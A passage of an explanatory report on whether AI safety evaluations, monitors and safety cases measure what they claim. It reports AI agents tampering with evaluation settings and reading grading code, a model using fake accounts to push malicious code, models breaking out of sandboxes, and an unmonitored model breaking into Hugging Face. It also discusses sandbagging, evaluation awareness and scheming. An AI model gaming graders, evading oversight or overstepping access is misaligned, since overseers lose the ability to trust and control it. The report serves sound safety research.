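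Errors can build up when an automated pipeline uses several models. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes a three-layer account of how this happens. In an invented example, one model writes the tasks, a second simulates the user and a third grades the results. If each works correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the scores are free of error. If all three are copies of the same model, they may also share mistakes that comparing their outputs would not reveal.

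A monitor does the same job while a model is in use. Developers typically have one AI model read another's actions and the reasoning the other model writes when planning them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. If testers know what share of incidents a monitor catches, they can correct for those it misses, as with the robotaxi developer's video judge. Without that figure, a month with no alarms is weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

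That share can also change with each new model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A monitor tested on last year's model may therefore miss more on this year's.

### Evidence for loss of control

Some of the hardest constructs to measure concern what a model might do against its developers' wishes. Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence for *loss of control*, which they define as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

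Uuk and colleagues adapted a framework that Salaudeen and colleagues published in 2025. Its users start with the claim they want to make, not with the test, and check whether the evidence is valid for that claim. Uuk and colleagues used three of the framework's five kinds of validity: construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the result holds elsewhere). They left out criterion validity because no accepted reference measurement exists for something like deception. They also left out consequential validity because they were judging claims, not how people use the tests.

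The analysis covers 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and eight properties described as important in published accounts of loss of control. Some studies bear on several properties, so there are 25 assessments in total. For each assessment, three of the researchers rated each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. If any kind of validity was rated "insufficient", the evidence was classed as "speculative". Otherwise, mostly cautionary ratings made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study had found, and mostly reasonable ratings made it "highly" plausible or implausible. The researchers then combined the judgements for each property.

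| Property | Assessments | Verdict | With stricter ratings | With more generous ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that works only in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
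| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a badly specified reward) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
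| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to achieve something) | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Plausible" here describes the quality and direction of the evidence. It isn't a probability, and "weakly plausible" doesn't mean that the risk is small.

None of the 25 assessments rated external validity as reasonable, mainly because the studies used artificial situations. In one test of self-preservation, a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal. A model that chose that act may have been trying to survive, solving the problem it was given, or playing a role.

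Uuk and colleagues think that strong evidence about models' most dangerous properties may be impossible to collect responsibly. Researchers can't let a model spread across the internet to see whether it can, just as they can't break volunteers' bones to set a limit for robots.

The ratings are judgements, and the raters were not fully independent, because they all had access to AI-generated critiques of the studies. The researchers also favoured influential studies, which are more likely to report striking behaviour. That should have made the evidence for loss of control look stronger, so it doesn't explain the weak verdicts. The age of the models is a bigger problem, particularly for situational awareness.

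### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

In biology, researchers have compared test scores with physical work. Developers and governments worry that AI models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. The usual tests consist of questions about biological facts, laboratory methods and what might have gone wrong in an experiment, and answers are scored on whether they match those of experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a researcher's account, published by METR (2026), of the trial described below.

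Benchmark scores depend partly on the form of the questions. *LABBench2* (2026), a revised biology benchmark, replaced earlier tasks with open-ended, more realistic ones, and models' accuracy fell by 26% to 46%.

A score for the model alone also doesn't show how much the model helps a person. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did using them.

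The research organisation Active Site then ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

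The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI access could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

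### Whether the tests or the trial misled

One interpretation is that question-based tests overstate the danger. The fourfold improvement on a computer shrank to an uncertain 1.42-fold improvement in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts write the questions in technical language and can recognise a bad answer, while a novice may do neither. The models often gave wrong details in one of the harder tasks, and people who used them more did no better in the cell-culture task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what to do with one's hands.

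The two ratios aren't directly comparable. In the cell-culture task, 55.3% of people succeeded without AI, so even perfect help could multiply the success rate by only 1.8. The studies also used different people and tasks.

The other interpretation is that the trial was too small. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The pooled estimate gives some reason to doubt effects much above 2.6, but the researchers chose that analysis after the trial.

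The models the participants used were also all more than 15 months old by December 2026, which is old for this field, and no comparable trial of newer models appears to have been published. Slow studies often have this problem. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

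Newer models may well help more. In its September *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, though it held its assessment of these risks "with some uncertainty". The trial tested earlier models, so it neither confirms nor refutes that judgement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that random assignment can show that access to AI caused a difference in a study, but not that the same would happen with other people, tasks or versions of the AI.

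The trial's results are consistent with a modest benefit for novices using mid-2025 models. The trial can't show that current models are harmless, and it doesn't measure the benefit to people with laboratory training, who might get more out of the same answers. But it shows that a developer can't infer the size of the danger from a model's score on test questions.

Success in the trial is itself a proxy for real-world harm. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and nobody was trying to cause harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their forecasts converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates, so some of their agreement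 may come from following the group.

### Models that recognise a test

Uuk and colleagues' "weakly implausible" verdict on situational awareness is out of date for at least one part of it, *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested or might be. AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

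This threatens a test's validity if the model then behaves differently, as Volkswagen's cars did on the rollers. Nobody has to program the difference into an AI model, since it can arise from training. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, a its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and u its rate in the others. Then

measured rate = q × a + (1 − q) × u.

The rate of bad behaviour in real use should resemble the rate in test runs that the model doesn't recognise as tests, provided it doesn't mistake real use for a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises 95% of test runs as tests and behaves badly in 3% of all test runs. If recognition makes no difference, the rate in unrecognised runs is also 3%. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, all the bad behaviour comes from the other 5% of runs, and the rate in those runs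 is 0.03 / 0.05, or 60%. If it behaves badly only when it recognises a test, the rate in unrecognised runs is zero. More runs would make the 3% more precise but would not narrow the range of zero to 60%.

AISI's 96% can't simply replace q, because a model may consider that it is being tested and still behave the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates awareness from *evaluation invariance*, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. An invariant model would give valid results even if it recognised every test.

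To measure when evaluation awareness matters, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and had an AI judge score whether the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met that standard, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

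The missing estimate makes Anthropic's other results harder to interpret. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the fall. Anthropic said that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

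In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of these runs, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of the test.

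The incident also shows that a model can be wrong about being in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning says the situation is simulated. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised deserves less weight, because a safe model and a cautious unsafe one would both behave well.

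More realistic tests should be harder for a model to recognise, since inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that it is being tested. But a more capable model may notice smaller inconsistencies. Testers can measure directly whether obvious signs of a test change the model's behaviour by running the same task with and without them. A difference shows that they do, but finding no difference doesn't show that the model behaves the same when it isn't being tested, because it may have recognised both versions as tests.

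### Models that can reach the grader

In July 2026, according to OpenAI, AI agents running on its models changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code from the company's research computers. A car on an emissions test can change its exhaust but not the analyser that measures it, whereas an agent that can change its evaluation settings could get a good score whether or not it behaved well. By Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, that score would provide almost no evidence. Reading the grading code is less drastic, but it lets an agent produce whatever the grader rewards instead of doing the task.

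Testers can't detect this interference by repeating the evaluation on the same computers, because the agent could affect every run. They need to keep the grader, its settings and a log of the agent's actions on a system the agent can't reach. After a breach, they also have to work out when it began, because any earlier score from the same computers could be affected too.

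## What safety cases for frontier AI can borrow

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all written safety cases into their policies on frontier models. Most of the evidence for these cases comes from tests, so the cases depend on proxies at least as heavily as a robotaxi's does. Some methods for checking proxies in cars, robots and medical devices can be used for frontier AI, but others need things it lacks, such as a record of past accidents.

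### From early proposals to company practice

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four arguments a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it wouldn't try, and, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The proposal does not cover companies that build products on someone else's model.

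Other researchers then wrote templates for particular claims, such as that a model can't carry out cyberattacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the types of claim, argument and evidence into a library that developers can use to assemble a case.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise much of this work for focusing mostly on whether a finished model behaves badly in tests. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights are only one step. They also criticise a template that supports the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly with evidence, without an argument linking the two. A developer would have to defend the proxy in that missing argument.

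OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to training, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing reports that under the guidelines a second employee writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The dissent report resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's documented search for defeaters, although its writer works for the company that wants to train the model.

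OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, introduced safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and one before release. The company can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But the monitoring it announced in August aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so a model could act for much longer than 35 seconds before anyone gives the order.

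### An argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability

The inability argument is attractive because a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals are. In 2025 Google DeepMind published such an argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and it has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances).
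2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. The evidence for the second premise is the model's results on proxy tasks.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The table marks where the argument depends on a proxy. The defeaters come from their review, and a developer would have to add and support the validity sub-claims.

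| Step | Proxy | Validity sub-claim | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm takes both stealth and awareness | Human employees' record under ordinary oversight | Oversight that contains people would contain a model too | A model works faster and produces more than people can review |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Failures on stealth tasks | A model that could evade oversight at work would pass these tasks | The model may fail on purpose |
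| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Failures on awareness tasks | The model won't learn in use what it didn't know in the test | Prompts, memory and web access can supply that knowledge |
| The deployed system lacks what the model lacks | The model tested without its usual tools | The software around the model doesn't supply the missing ability | That software can chain harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence |
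| The claim holds until the next test | The latest test result | Abilities won't cross the threshold before then | Developers train for some of these abilities because they make the product more useful |

The first step has a counterexample. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. That damage required only access to a privileged update system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth. Barrett and colleagues also cite a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, but that is below their $1 billion minimum for severe financial harm. Both events were accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can let severe damage through, but not how easily a model could cause it deliberately.

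The second premise holds if either ability is missing, so testing for both provides a safety margin, but a smaller one if both tests can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that each test has a 10% chance of wrongly showing that an ability is missing. If the errors are independent, both tests are wrong 1% of the time. If half of each 10% comes from a shared cause, such as a model that deliberately underperforms on both tests, they are both wrong at least 5% of the time, which is at least five times as often.

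Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results moderately support the narrow claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in use. Two of them also tried Bloomfield and Rushby's method of weighing evidence. They found that the exercise helped them examine the tests from different angles, but they did not find its results useful.

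The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make one. They also praised it as unusually explicit about its weaknesses.

Stronger models leave less room for such arguments. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can't argue that Astra is unable to mount serious cyberattacks, so its case has to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour.

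Wrongly judging a model incapable has already had consequences. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

### Applying the lessons from physical systems

Pulse oximeters passed testing on their average accuracy, which hid errors in one group. A monitor's average catch rate can likewise hide a weakness, such as the robotaxi developer's video judge had at night. Testing each group separately is easier for AI than for medicine because testers can generate thousands of examples, but choosing the groups is harder because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model might misbehave. According to Bu, monitoring under OpenAI's guidelines should catch a high share of *known* kinds of misbehaviour.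 That share is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch unknown kinds.

The Boeing 737 MAX relied on one sensor because its makers assumed that pilots would cope with a fault. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's judgement of its model similarly made a second check seem unnecessary. OpenAI now uses classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes each *token* (a word or part of a word), which takes about 20% more computing. They may catch misbehaviour that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning. But the internal activity and the written reasoning come from the same network, and training could alter both, so they are less independent than the switch and laser scanner in the factory robot's cage. A record of the model's actions, kept on a separate computer, would be a better second signal.

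In the CAST trial, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths. Training could likewise improve a model's test results without making it safer. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In that work, a training method cut measured scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If the training also made the model better at recognising tests, scheming in real use might have fallen by less.

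CAST's investigators found the problem by counting deaths, but nobody can run a trial that counts catastrophes. As a partial substitute, developers can train two copies of a model, one with the new method and one without, and compare them on a measure that neither was trained on. After serious incidents, OpenAI's guidelines call for related experiments in which researchers remove parts of the training to find what caused the behaviour.

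The force limits for robots and the thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities both rest on little evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The robot limits at least draw on measurements of when contact starts to hurt, but nobody has comparable data linking a model's stealth to the harm it would do. Uplift trials can provide some such data for biology, but not for loss of control.

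A safety margin is a more practical remedy. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical ones and assumes that if a model stays under the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical one. That works only if abilities grow by less than the margin from one test to the next. OpenAI is rewriting its framework because it has decided that the current one no longer fits the systems it is building. A company that sets its own safety standards can also weaken them, so it should publish its reasons for any change.

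Waymo's crash rate could be well below or well above the human rate, depending on which collisions are counted. Definitions of severe AI harm vary too. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while Barrett and colleagues included incidents with 100 deaths. An accident that killed 500 people but did little financial damage would count only under the second definition. OpenAI's guidelines require the company to publish its findings on serious incidents, but OpenAI decides which incidents are serious. A common definition would help, as would a denominator such as the hours AI agents worked. Companies could calculate those hours from their logs, so the obstacles are getting them to agree on what to measure and to disclose the results.

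Regulators responded to Volkswagen's test mode by measuring exhaust on the road. Frontier models can also recognise tests, and their developers can similarly compare test results with records of real use. OpenAI's guidelines require tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use, and require that models that adapt to tests be tracked. Developers can only partly apply the regulators' remedy, because an exhaust analyser measures a gas directly, whereas a person or another model has to judge from the records whether an agent misbehaved, and may miss incidents.

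### What AI lacks and what it makes easier

Frontier AI has no agreed reference measurement for constructs such as deception. Lee and colleagues note that developers often rely instead on proxy scores or on showing that a system is "no worse than baseline". A series of such comparisons can miss a gradual rise in risk. If developers count an increase in risk of up to 5% over the previous version as no worse, ten successive updates could make a model 63% riskier than the original without failing any comparison.

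The worst harms from frontier AI have no accident record, so nobody can check whether a surrogate predicts them. Google's researchers could do this for hard braking because crashes are recorded. A model may also change its behaviour when it recognises a test, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring the oxygen in a patient's blood.

Operating conditions are also less stable for frontier AI. A robotaxi company can limit its claim to one software version in one city, but a general-purpose model may serve any user on almost any task. Lee and colleagues add that companies building on another developer's model may not control when that model changes.

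*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), by a team that includes Barrett and Bloomfield, describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. RobotCorp would benefit from having a safety case for the model to build into its own, but frontier developers don't currently provide one. When the team adapted Google DeepMind's argument to RobotCorp, it saw a strong case for dropping the inability claim.

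Some checks are easier for AI than for physical systems. A developer can restart a model from exactly the same point and repeat a task thousands of times, which matters for inability claims. Suppose a model fails all 60 of its attempts at a cyberattack. By the 3/n rule, it could still succeed in 5% of attempts, and an attacker who tried 100 times would then succeed at least once with a probability of

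1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

A developer needs about 5,800 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that 100 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing at least one success. That many runs would be impractical with people, but a developer can automate them. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the model is really trying, and the result applies only to the model version and kind of attack tested.

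Developers can also keep complete logs, including logs of runs where nothing seemed to go wrong. Crash investigators rarely have records of every uneventful journey.

Inspecting a model's internals might reveal an ability that the model doesn't show in tests, but the inspection tool needs validation too. Developers can create a reference measurement by training a hidden behaviour into a copy of the model and checking whether the tool finds it. The tool's success rate in this check is probably an overestimate, as with the failures planted to test the robotaxi's video judge.

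### Can these safety cases succeed?

Feakins and colleagues think safety cases can work for frontier AI if developers start with hazards and collect evidence from early development until they retire the system. Their example covers deceptive models and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and requires evidence from development, deployment and use for each hazard. They also think a written argument helps developers find gaps in their own precautions. Barrett and colleagues also support safety cases, provided that outsiders can challenge them. Their review of Google DeepMind's argument took about four person-months and was possible only because the company had published it.

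An argument would lose much of this benefit if nobody understood it. The RobotCorp team warns that developers increasingly use AI to write safety documents, which can look coherent even if no one has thought them through. The team proposes testing whether the person who approves a system can explain the safety case, use it to make predictions and say what would change their decision. It has designed such tests but has not yet tried them on anyone.

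Others doubt that safety cases help at this stage. Feakins and colleagues recount the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that writing one has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could stop testing once it had a single compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reject this too, because safety engineers keep reassessing military systems until the systems are withdrawn.

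That reply doesn't solve the problem of weak evidence. Barrett and colleagues themselves argue that tests of a model's behaviour can't, on their own, justify a decision with such high stakes. An invented example shows why. Suppose a developer wants the chance of catastrophe to be below 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that its main test is invalid, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, then the risk from this source alone is

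0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%.

More runs of the same test wouldn't reduce doubt about the test itself. The developer would need to make the test more credible or add safeguards that work even if the test is wrong. Barrett and colleagues also want evidence about how the developer builds its models and makes decisions.

A third group puts more weight on outside auditors or fixed rules. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter to its oversight bodies titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, because safety staff need independent experts and must be able to raise concerns without fear. They also wanted a firm rule that companies should not adopt developments that make models harder to monitor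 as long as they depend on monitoring for safety.

Events at OpenAI support the concern about relying on a company's own judgement. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned executives about weak security before the Hugging Face break-in, but the executives wanted testing to proceed quickly so that models could come out on time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and called for rigour like that of a nuclear plant. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

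In November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would carry out assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI also supports mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities, and a California bill on standards for AI auditors (OpenAI).

Fixed rules avoid the proxy problem only if compliance is easier to measure than safety. An inspector can check whether a training system is connected to the internet without knowing what the model can do. But a rule that applies above a certain level of ability requires the same uncertain tests as a safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning parts of safety cases into hard standards, but Feakins and colleagues object that this would remove the flexibility safety cases are meant to provide.

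Outside auditors have less reason to favour release than the developer does, but if they only rerun the developer's tests, they will repeat its errors. To find a bad proxy, they need access to the logs, the model's internals and the cases the developer's graders marked as safe.
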